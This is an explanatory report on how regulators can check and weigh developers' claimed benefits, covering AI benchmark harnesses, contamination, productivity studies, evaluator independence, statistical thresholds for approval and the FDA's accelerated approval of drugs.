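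A regulator should use a study's funding source to decide where to spend its checking budget. A company-funded model with many assumptions needs a re-analysis more than a company-funded trial whose methods were publicly registered before it began. The regulator shouldn't reject a study because a company paid for it, since that would leave almost no studies to review. It also shouldn't routinely add 50% to every company's ratio, because that would punish honest companies and encourage the others to exaggerate more.

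### Running the tests again

Some claims are easy to retest. Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. The FTC also said that the tool's AI model had been trained only for academic writing, although Workado claimed to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well.

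Workado settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. According to the FTC, under the final order the company can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has supporting evidence, which it must keep.

Checking the 98% claim would have cost very little. A tester could run the detector on 100 pieces of ordinary writing, some by people and some by AI. A detector that is right 98% of the time would get ten or more wrong in less than one in 10,000 such tests, while one that is right 53% of the time would get about 47 wrong. By comparison, a trial of the hospital model would need about 12,000 patients. The tester would have to use the kind of writing customers submit, though, because the detector might have done much better on student essays.

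Frontier models are harder to retest because the score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness gives the model each task, carries out the actions in its answers and determines how much of its earlier work remains in the model's input.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on a standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets too long.

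Those two scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the one with OpenAI's features, so the harness made a bigger difference than the headline scores suggest. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the harness with OpenAI's features, and its scores there cost less to produce than those on the standard harness.

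In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When the reasoning was kept and old history was summarized, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%.

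A regulator should choose the harness to fit the claim. If a developer claims that hospitals will get a certain result from its product, the regulator should test the product in the set-up that hospitals will have, including the developer's own features. If the developer claims that its model is better than a rival's, the regulator should test both models in the same harness, or test each with the best features its developer offers.

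It makes no sense to compare two models when only one has the better harness, but a comparison like that spread widely after Astra's release. People set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW traces how this happened in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admits that it had published the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still much better than Sol, but a regulator who relied on the 99.9% figure would have overestimated the difference.

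A developer can also try several settings and report only the best score. The choice of setting made little difference on the harness with OpenAI's features, where Astra's six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but on the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize published all twelve scores, and a regulator should expect the same from a firm.

A score can also be misleading because of *contamination*, which happens when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce answers from that data instead of working them out. Repeating the same test won't reveal this, because the model will do just as well again. The checker needs new questions of the same kind, preferably written after the training ended. If the score falls from 95% to 70% on the new questions, contamination is a likely explanation, but the new questions may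 also be harder. Having a few doctors answer both sets would help show whether they are.

Keeping the questions secret makes contamination less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a useful test, because the test may still measure the wrong skill. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers compete for good test scores. In the simulation, secret questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. The paper uses these results only to suggest ideas for further research.

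The test may have mistakes. If the answer key to a 100-question medical exam has five wrong answers, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A checker can have specialists review the questions on which good models are marked wrong. The specialists should also review some that are marked right, because a model that scores 100% on this exam probably had access to the answer key.

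### Why users' impressions are weak evidence

The survey of satisfied nurses is the easiest evidence for the developer to collect. The nurses may be sincere, but each sees only how long a job takes with the model and has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) shows how far off such guesses can be. For this METR experiment, the researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. After a programmer had described a task and forecast how long it would take, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for it.

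| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| AI researchers' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The plausible range for the measured result was 2% to 39% more time. Even the low end is far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had experienced. They were wrong about whether AI had helped, although they had just done the work.

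The 19% figure is not a sound estimate for current tools, which are several generations newer. Even at the time, it applied only to people who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI was useless in other settings. The gap between belief and measurement is more likely than the 19% figure to apply to other products, because people using a newer tool still can't see how long the job would have taken without it.

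METR tried to update the result in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges included zero (METR, 2026). METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but called its data "very weak evidence" for how much.

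The experiment had run into problems with the selection of both programmers and tasks. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

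Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 50% on the other three, so the average saving is 18.5%. If she keeps those three out of the experiment, it will measure a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of its published data, offers some support. It estimated a saving of about 20% after trying to adjust for the missing tasks and people, but it used values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. METR also relied partly on conversations with its participants, the kind of evidence that had misled everyone the first time.

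METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each person to use AI for every task or for none, but then even more of the people who are enthusiastic about AI might refuse to take part. A regulator can avoid some of these problems by requiring the comparison early, because hospitals that have never used the model will accept a year without it much more readily than hospitals whose staff depend on it.

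User surveys are still useful for some things. Nurses are the best source on whether they like the model, and if they report that it often gives them the wrong patient's file, the regulator should find out why. But nurses' satisfaction can't establish that fewer patients die or return to hospital, however many of them are surveyed.

### Who pays the checker

An evaluator paid only for good results isn't independent, but one paid a fixed fee can also lose money by reporting bad results. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, whatever it finds, and both expect the arrangement to last ten years. If an unfavourable report in the first year would make the developer hire someone else, that report would cost the evaluator $18 million in future fees. The evaluator would know this even if nobody mentioned it. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payment that depends on the result,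 but it would leave this incentive in place.

Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if they take money from the developers they test or sell them other services. A group of outside evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw from a case. The conditions are sensible, but the developer could still choose which evaluator to hire.

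It would be better for the firm to pay the regulator and for the regulator to choose the checker. The checker's next contract then doesn't depend on pleasing the firm, and taxpayers don't have to pay for the review. The regulator could also:

- appoint the checker for a fixed term that the firm can't shorten
- require it to declare any other work for the firm or its rivals
- let it publish its findings without the firm's permission
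- have a second checker repeat a random sample of its work

Under this arrangement, a checker may try to please the regulator instead of the developer. A regulator that has promised faster approvals, for example, might prefer checkers who find fewer faults. Few people are qualified to check frontier AI, and a strict rule against past work for developers could exclude most of them. The regulator may have to accept some checkers who have worked for developers, but not let them check their former employers' products.

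Outside reviewers can also be wrong, and their mistakes matter more as decision-makers rely on them more. The British drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, calculates in *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) that the cost-effectiveness ratio NICE's committees used was closer to the outside reviewers' figure than to the company's in 55% of cases in 2023–24 and in 70% a year later. The reviewers could have improved, the companies' models could have got worse, or the committees could have become more cautious.

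The firm should be able to reply before the regulator decides. OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive for complaining about the ARC-AGI-3 harness, but it identified a real difference between the test and the way people use the model. ARC Prize kept the standard harness and now says it will report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. Regulators should likewise let the firm add information but not remove a result it dislikes.

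An independent checker will still depend on the firm for some facts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after the models' release, mostly from outsiders. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly than the developers, but only the developers could say with authority where their training data came from or what a model had cost to build. Someone who wants to know whether a medical exam was in the training data also depends on the developer, and needs the kind of access that auditors have asked for.

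### Warning signs

A regulator can't check everything in a file. These signs suggest where to look first:

- The firm compares its best set-up with a rival's ordinary one.
- It reports one score and doesn't say how many times it ran the test.
- The score drops sharply on new questions, or is higher than the mistakes in the answer key should allow.
- The tests cover a narrower range of material than the claim does.
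- Most of the benefit comes after the study ended.
- Changing one assumption turns a saving into a cost.
- The firm is almost certain of its result but has varied only a few of its assumptions.
- Two figures in the file can't both be true.
- Many participants dropped out or refused to join, and the firm can't say how they differed from the rest.
- The main evidence is that users think the product helps.
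- The firm chose the checker, can replace it, or had to approve its report.

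## Weighing a benefit that remains uncertain

A regulator will usually still have doubts after checking the evidence. A drug that beat the placebo in its trial may have done so by luck. A developer's benefit figure may have passed review, but the true figure could be a tenth of it. The regulator must decide despite these doubts, and how it treats them also affects which firms choose to apply.

### Why a fixed threshold invites weak applications

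Regulators often set a test's *false-positive rate*, the chance that a useless product passes, at 5%. As with drug trials, a large enough profit still makes it worth testing a useless product. If the test costs $20 million and approval would bring $2 billion in profit, a firm with a useless product can expect 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, from applying.

To discourage the firm, the regulator must keep the chance of a lucky pass, multiplied by the profit, below the cost of the test. That requires

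false-positive rate < cost of the test ÷ profit from approval

which here means below 1%.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived this rule by treating the test as a deterrent to firms that know their products are useless. A rate far below 1% would not deter more of these firms, but it would reject more good products. A regulator with a reliable estimate of how many good and bad proposals exist could be somewhat laxer, letting in a few slightly harmful products to accept more good ones. But bad proposals are easy to come up with, and the more of them there are, the closer the best rule gets to the simple ratio.

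The ratio varies a lot between products. In lecture slides titled *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) put the cost of an average drug's final-stage trials at $119.2 million and the profit from approval at $802 million, which gives a limit of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth sell about 5.5 times as much, so their limit is 2.7%. A fixed 5% is therefore stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lax for the most profitable ones. (The $802 million is really the average research spending per approved drug, which he used because other economists had found it to be close to average profits.)

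*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) calculates what a company could expect from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | Loses $49 million | Loses $44 million | Gains $13 million |
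| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | Loses $45 million | Breaks even | Gains $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | Loses $1 million | Gains $444 million | Gains $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

### How many approvals are false

The share of approvals that are false can differ from the test's false-positive rate, though the two are easily confused. If 300 of 1,000 products work, a test that detects 80% of working products passes 240 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also passes 35 of the 700 useless ones. The regulator then approves 275 products, of which 35, or about 13%, are useless.

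If each firm instead runs five independent tests and submits the best result, almost all 300 working products pass. A useless product's chance of passing at least one test rises to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), so about 158 of the 700 useless products pass too. About 35% of approvals then go to useless products, even though every submitted result met the 5% standard.

The mix of applicants matters just as much. If only 100 of the 1,000 products worked and each were tested once, 36% of approvals would go to products that don't work. In an example from Bates and colleagues, with 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the figure is 56%. The prospect of a large profit makes such a mix more likely because it makes useless drugs worth testing.

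Suppose the regulator cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and keeps the tests the same size. By the usual formula, each test now detects only about 56% of working products. The regulator approves 169 good products and 7 useless ones, so false approvals fall to 4% of approvals, but it refuses 131 good products instead of 60. Detecting 80% of working products again would take about 62% more participants. If that raised the cost of a test from $20 million to $32 million, the highest false-positive rate that still deters useless products would rise to 1.6%, so the rate would not need to be quite as strict as 1%.

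This calculation assumes that developers submit the same 700 useless products whatever the regulator does. If developers know their products are useless and would lose money by applying, many won't apply, and the share of false approvals will be lower than 4%.

Repeated attempts are less of a problem when each one is expensive. If a useless product has a 1% chance of passing a $20 million test and earning $2 billion, another attempt is worth $20 million on average, so the firm gains nothing by trying again. But it costs little to measure five outcomes in the same trial and report whichever looks best. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that regulators should correct for multiple tests to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of tests. If measuring five outcomes costs no more than measuring one, the regulator can divide the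 1% threshold by five and require each outcome to meet 0.2%, but it needs no correction if each outcome requires its own full-price trial. Tests of AI models are often closer to the first case, because running a benchmark again may cost almost nothing.

### Letting permitted sales grow with the evidence

Under a pass-or-fail rule, a drug that barely passes gets the same market as one that passes easily. Bates and colleagues would instead tie the permitted profit to the strength of the evidence, which they measure with an *e-value*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines this as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. The firm may earn up to the cost of its test multiplied by the e-value. A useless product then on average earns back no more than the cost of its test, so the firm has no reason to apply.

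Here is a made-up schedule for a $20 million test:

| Test result | Chance if the product is useless | Chance if it works | e-value | Permitted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 20% | 0 | Nothing |
| Good | 9% | 40% | 5 | $100 million |
| Excellent | 1% | 40% | 55 | $1.1 billion |

The developer of a useless product can expect $9 million from the second row and $11 million from the third, exactly the cost of the test. With a working product, the developer can expect $480 million.

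The method is closely related to the simple ratio. To earn the full $2 billion, a firm would need an e-value of 100. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), in its summary of this research, gives a general inequality that implies a useless product reaches 100 at most 1% of the time. One advantage over a fixed threshold is that the regulator needs to know the cost of the test but not the value of the market.

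However, Bates and colleagues prove that a firm will choose an all-or-nothing schedule if it cares only about its average profit and can choose any schedule that meets the condition. In the example, it would ask for $2 billion after an excellent result and nothing otherwise. A firm with a useless product would still expect only $20 million, but one with a working product would expect $800 million. Graded schedules therefore appeal mainly to firms that can't afford a 60% chance of getting nothing. They may also suit a regulator that wants fewer people to use a weakly proven product. The FDA doesn't control profits, so a regulator would probably have to limit something else, such as the number of hospitals that can buy the product.

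Trials often change as they run. If a firm checks its results five times and stops as soon as they pass a 5% test, a useless product's chance of passing rises to about 14%. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the e-value method so that a firm can stop whenever it likes. They use a running measure of evidence that a useless product has at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever pushing to 10, a 1-in-50 chance of ever pushing to 50, and so on. The regulator can then attach rewards to milestones:

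- $50 million when the evidence reaches 10, which is worth at most $5 million to a useless product
- another $250 million at 50, worth at most $5 million
- another $1 billion at 100, worth at most $10 million

The total is $20 million, so a firm with a useless product still can't expect a profit, no matter how it chooses when to stop. But in this version the firm pays the whole cost at the start, whereas a real trial costs more the longer it lasts. The firm also keeps its earlier rewards if the evidence later weakens, which is one reason to make approvals expire.

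### Firms that are unsure of their own products

The 1% limit deters firms that know their products are useless, but most firms don't know whether their products work. Suppose the regulator sets the rate at 0.5%, to be safe, and a firm thinks its drug has a 1-in-160 chance of working. The drug has about a 0.5% chance of passing by luck and another 0.5% chance of passing because it works and the test detects this. A 1% chance of $2 billion is worth $20 million, so the firm just breaks even by applying. If all applicants are like this one, about half of the approvals will be false.

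Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) derive the general formula for this worst case in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*. In the example, the regulator would have to cut the rate to about 0.1% to be sure that no more than 10% of approvals were false. Tetenov also considered unsure firms and again reached the simple ratio, but he assumed that the regulator gains more from a product the better it is, so a few excellent drugs can make up for many useless ones.

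False approvals are less of a problem when firms are cautious. Shi and colleagues consider a $200 million trial with a 0.5% false-positive rate, for a drug that would earn $25 billion if it worked. At most 39% of approvals would be false if firms cared only about average profit, and at most 23% if they strongly disliked risk. Both limits are uncomfortably high, though they are not forecasts.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) focuses more on the risk of shutting out good products. In their model, firms choose whether to apply and how large a trial to run. Each market has a critical threshold at which useless products stop being worth testing, and any stricter rule keeps out effective products without preventing any more false approvals. For a cancer drug with lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, they put this threshold between 10% and 20%.

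That is far more lenient than the table from Bates and colleagues would suggest, mostly because the two papers count different costs. Hossain and colleagues include the fixed cost of developing a cancer drug, a median of about $650 million, while Bates and colleagues count only $50 million for the final trials. Dividing these costs by $5 billion gives 13% and 1%. The larger figure is reasonable for a firm deciding whether to start developing a drug. But a firm with an abandoned drug has already spent that money, so only the cost of the trial can deter it. Since drug companies have many abandoned drugs, a regulator worried about weak applications should use something closer to the smaller figure.

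Hossain and colleagues also find that a firm with a useless product will choose the smallest trial the rules allow, which is a good reason to set a minimum size. A regulator can misjudge how strict it is if it looks only at applicants. When it relaxes the threshold, more products that are only slightly better than existing ones may apply and fail, so the failure rate among good applicants can rise even though more good products reach the market.

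A regulator could also get firms to reveal how confident they are in their products. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how to do this with a menu of tests. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion, and firms can choose between a test with a 1% false-positive rate and an otherwise identical test with a 5% rate that costs $140 million more. Using the detection rates from earlier (56% and 80%), a firm that is 80% sure of its product raises its chance of passing from about 45% to 65% by choosing the lenient test. That increase is worth $200 million, more than the extra cost, so the firm chooses the lenient test. A firm that is only 20% sure would raise its chance from 12% to 20%, which is worth only $80 million, so it chooses the strict test. Each firm gets a test that suits it better than a single threshold would.

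The idea is clever, but a regulator would have trouble explaining to the public why a company can pay $140 million for an easier test. A small firm might also be very confident but lack the money.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The simple ratio depends on the cost of the firm's test and the firm's expected profit, both of which the firm knows better than the regulator. A firm that wants a lenient threshold will exaggerate the cost and play down the profit. The regulator can check the cost against invoices, but it can't check the expected profit that way because it is a forecast.

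A useless product may also earn less than a good one. Bates and colleagues point out that insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, and that patients may sue. Their table leaves this out, so it probably overstates the temptation. But the approach also assumes that a useless product can pass only by luck. A firm that hides trials or picks an easy comparison can raise its chance of passing well above 5%, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

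For AI, the test may be too cheap to deter developers with poor models. If a benchmark run costs $10,000 and release is worth $1 billion, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.001% to deter them, and few benchmarks are that reliable. The regulator could require a more expensive study or charge a fee. With a 5% false-positive rate and $1 billion at stake, the fee would have to be about $50 million, which would also keep out small developers with good models.

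### Discounting by track record

Another source of error, besides chance, is that people who propose projects tend to be optimistic about them. A regulator can estimate how optimistic by comparing the forecasts for similar past projects with what happened, then adjust the new forecast accordingly. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, calls such a group of past projects a *reference class*.

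*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) found that rail projects attracted on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and that about nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. If the promoters of a new line predict 20 million passengers a year, a regulator who knows nothing else about it should expect about 10 million. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but actual traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast, so halving a road forecast would usually make it worse.

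The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending includes this kind of adjustment. After a 2002 review of 50 large projects, the Treasury told officials to start by adding up to 24% to the estimated cost of a standard building, up to 66% for unusual civil engineering, and up to 200% for equipment and development projects. Officials can reduce the addition as they show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. The same approach works for benefits. It also partly answers the objection that a routine markdown punishes honest firms, because a firm with good evidence can get a smaller one.

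A firm that expects the regulator to halve the benefit it claims may double the figure first. The regulator can discourage this by keeping a record of each firm's past claims and results, and discounting claims most heavily from the firms that exaggerated most. Until a new firm has a record, the regulator applies the average discount for its class.

A frontier model is hard to place in a reference class because few developers have made precise claims about benefits to society that anyone later measured. METR's first experiment did compare programmers' forecasts with measured results, but one experiment with early-2025 tools is hardly a reference class. For now, any percentage a regulator takes off a developer's claimed benefit is mostly a judgement.

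### Zero, a discount or a range

A regulator can fairly count an unverified benefit as zero when the firm knew it had to test the claim and could have done so at a reasonable cost. The FDA more or less did this with the flavoured e-cigarettes. This approach gives firms a strong reason to produce evidence and saves the regulator from arguing over guesses. But zero is often a poor estimate, and some benefits can't be verified in advance. If a benefit takes ten years to appear, a regulator that always counted such benefits as zero would refuse some very good products.

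A discount makes more sense when the benefit is probably both real and exaggerated, as with forecasts of rail passengers. Its size should be based on a decent record of how past forecasts compared with results. Without that record, a figure such as 50% is made up, and the regulator should say so and try other percentages so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

When there is no useful record, the regulator can accept a wide range of benefit estimates if the decision would be the same at both ends. If a product's expected harm is $1 billion and its benefit is between $2 billion and $10 billion, the regulator can approve it without knowing more. If the benefit is between nothing and $10 billion, the regulator can't decide from the range alone. It shouldn't use the midpoint, because the firm could then raise the midpoint just by claiming $20 billion. A wide range is also more acceptable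 when the regulator can easily reverse the approval.

### A hypothetical model release

Suppose a developer claims that releasing a new frontier model would be worth $10 billion a year to the public. (All the figures here are invented.) The regulator finds that existing models could supply 80% of this, so the benefit attributable to the new model is $2 billion. The developer hasn't verified that figure, and the regulator halves it to allow for optimism, which leaves $1 billion.

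The release might also lead to a disaster that does $50 billion of harm. The two sides balance when

yearly probability × $50 billion = $1 billion

so release breaks even at a 2% yearly probability. This must be the probability that the release adds, since the regulator has already subtracted what existing models do from the benefit and should do the same for the harm. Over five years, 2% a year adds up to nearly a 10% chance of disaster.

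| Change to one input | Yearly benefit that counts | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1 billion | 2% |
| Existing models supply 50% of the benefit | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| Existing models supply 90% | $500 million | 1% |
| No discount for optimism | $2 billion | 4% |
| An 80% discount | $400 million | 0.8% |
| A $10 billion harm | $1 billion | 10% |
| A $500 billion harm | $1 billion | 0.2% |

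Release breaks even at 50% with the three most favourable changes together, and at 0.04% with the three least favourable. A regulator that reported only the 2% figure would hide most of its uncertainty. The calculation still helps the regulator decide what to check. For example, the net benefit halves if existing models supply 90% of the benefit instead of 80%, and the regulator could investigate this within weeks by giving older models the same tasks.

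### When further testing is worth the delay

More testing is worthwhile only if a possible result would change the decision. Suppose the regulator values the benefit at $1 billion a year and thinks the model adds either a 0.2% or a 0.6% annual risk of a $50 billion loss. The expected harm is then $100 million or $300 million a year, so the regulator should allow the release either way. If the two risks are equally likely, a six-month delay to find out which is right would lose about $400 million of net benefit without changing the decision.

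Now say the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. The average is 1.75%, just below break-even, so the regulator would narrowly approve if it had to decide today. Suppose also that better models will replace this one in two years, whenever its release takes place. The choices look like this:

| Choice | Expected net benefit over the two years |
|---|---|
| Release now | $250 million |
| Six-month test that always identifies the higher risk | $512 million |
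| Six-month test that identifies it half the time | $325 million |
| One-year test that identifies it half the time | $200 million |

In this example, each test costs $50 million and never raises a false alarm, and the regulator refuses the release if the test finds the higher risk. Even a mediocre test justifies a six-month delay, but it doesn't justify a year's delay. Developers are therefore right that delay sacrifices benefits, but the loss depends on the net benefit of release, which may be much smaller than the benefit they announce.

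### What the sums leave out

In the break-even sum, a 2% chance of losing $50 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than $1 billion to avoid that gamble, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The sum also includes only one size of disaster. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster would add $1 billion to the expected harm and cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can measure a probability that small with much confidence.

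Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. If the regulator waits and the model turns out to be safe, it can still approve the release six months late. If it approves the release and the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies. Deaths are also permanent, even when a cost-benefit analysis gives them a dollar value. When a release can't be reversed but a delay can, the regulator should require the expected benefits to exceed the expected harms by a margin.

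Finally, the people who gain may not be the people at risk. The $1 billion might go mostly to companies that use the model, while the $50 billion falls on people who have never heard of it. At break-even, the total is the same as without the release, but the people at risk are worse off and nobody has compensated them.

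## Approving with conditions

A regulator can issue a *conditional approval* instead of refusing a product or approving it permanently. The approval lapses, or the regulator can withdraw it, if later evidence doesn't confirm the benefit.

A hypothetical product has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it is worth $300 million a year to the public. If it doesn't, it costs the public $200 million a year in wasted money and side effects. On average the public would lose $50 million a year, so a regulator that had to decide once, for ten years, would refuse approval. But two years of use would reveal whether the product works.

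| When a useless product leaves the market | Average result over ten years | Lowest chance of working that justifies approval |
|---|---|---|
| After two years | Gains $620 million | 12% |
| After six years | Gains $60 million | 29% |
| Never | Loses $500 million | 40% |

The regulator can accept a product that will probably fail, provided it removes failures from the market quickly, because this limits the losses and keeps the gains from products that succeed. A four-year delay in removing failures eliminates nine-tenths of the gain.

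If a trial before approval could settle the question in the same two years, refusing until then would gain $720 million, which beats all three rows. "Yes, for now" therefore makes most sense when the benefit may be large, better evidence can only come from use, and the regulator can really withdraw its permission. (Above a 40% chance of working, the product does more good than harm on average from the first day, so waiting has a cost too.)

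### A substitute measure now, a trial later

The best-known conditional approval is the FDA's accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, when people with HIV urgently needed new drugs. It works like this:

1. The company shows that its drug improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy such as tumour size that the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.
2. The FDA approves the drug for a serious condition that existing treatments don't deal with well.
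3. The company sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to check the real benefit.
4. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one, or withdraws it.

Accelerated approval doesn't quite meet the second condition, since a company could run the confirmatory trial before selling anything. The argument for approving early is that people with a fatal cancer can't wait. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs approved this way and found that the FDA typically allowed about four years for the confirmatory trials.

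### What happened to the cancer drugs

In a 2024 paper in JAMA, Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 accelerated approvals granted for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had become regular approvals, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still undecided (RAPS, 2024).

AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that only 43% of the drugs, or about 20, had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. Liu and colleagues defined clinical benefit as longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA must therefore have given regular approval to at least nine drugs that hadn't shown either.

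The FDA could do this because it often accepted another proxy. Liu and colleagues found that about 40% of all 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023 were based on longer survival, and 44% on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Most of the others were based on how many patients' tumours shrank. One drug got regular approval although its confirmatory trial had failed. Edward Cliff, the senior author, warned that the FDA loses much of its leverage once a drug has regular approval, because it has more trouble getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug.

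The 43% isn't the share of drugs that work, because seven trials were unfinished and larger or longer trials might find benefits that earlier ones missed. Some of the improvements may also have been too small for patients to notice.

A low success rate could still be worthwhile if the successes were large. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, gained from getting drugs before the FDA had settled whether they worked. Across 90 approved uses and about 179,000 patients, early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

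Three of the 90 uses, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of those extra years. More than half of the patients took drugs that hadn't been shown to extend life, and 17% took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. The cost per year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates come from a model that extended survival curves past the end of some trials. Still, they make it hard to call the whole scheme a failure or a success. Refusing all 90 uses would have meant losing three very good approvals, which a regulator could have kept while spending much less by withdrawing the poor ones faster.

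### Late trials

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had unfinished trials, as Managed Healthcare Executive reports. In 35 of those, at least one trial had missed its original completion date, and four drugs had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue, according to AJMC (2025).

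A late trial is some evidence against the drug, much like a firm's silence about a study. A company that expects good news has reason to finish quickly, while one that expects bad news earns money for as long as the trial lasts. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* fits that explanation. Among 102 cancer approvals that eventually became regular ones, those for the drugs with the largest benefits tended to do so soonest. Some delays have innocent causes, though. BioPharma Dive lists changes in the usual treatment, which can make a trial's comparison out of date, and the sale of the drug to another company.

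### Aducanumab and the 2022 reform

In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Biogen's aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that had succeeded in one trial and failed in another. The FDA based the approval on a surrogate, a reduction in amyloid, which is a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's advisory panel had voted against approval, and some members resigned. The first label didn't limit the drug to an early stage of the disease, or even to patients with confirmed amyloid (Pharmacy Times, 2025). Biogen had until about 2030 to confirm that the drug helped patients.

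In April 2022, before the confirmatory trial had finished, Medicare decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials, which removed most of the market. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial. (AJMC dates the withdrawal to January and Pharmacy Times to November, probably because Biogen announced it in January and kept supplying existing patients until the autumn.) The restriction protected Medicare's budget, but nobody found out whether aducanumab slowed Alzheimer's.

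Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report progress every six months, according to RAPS. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency can also withdraw approvals more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024). Approvals still don't expire automatically.

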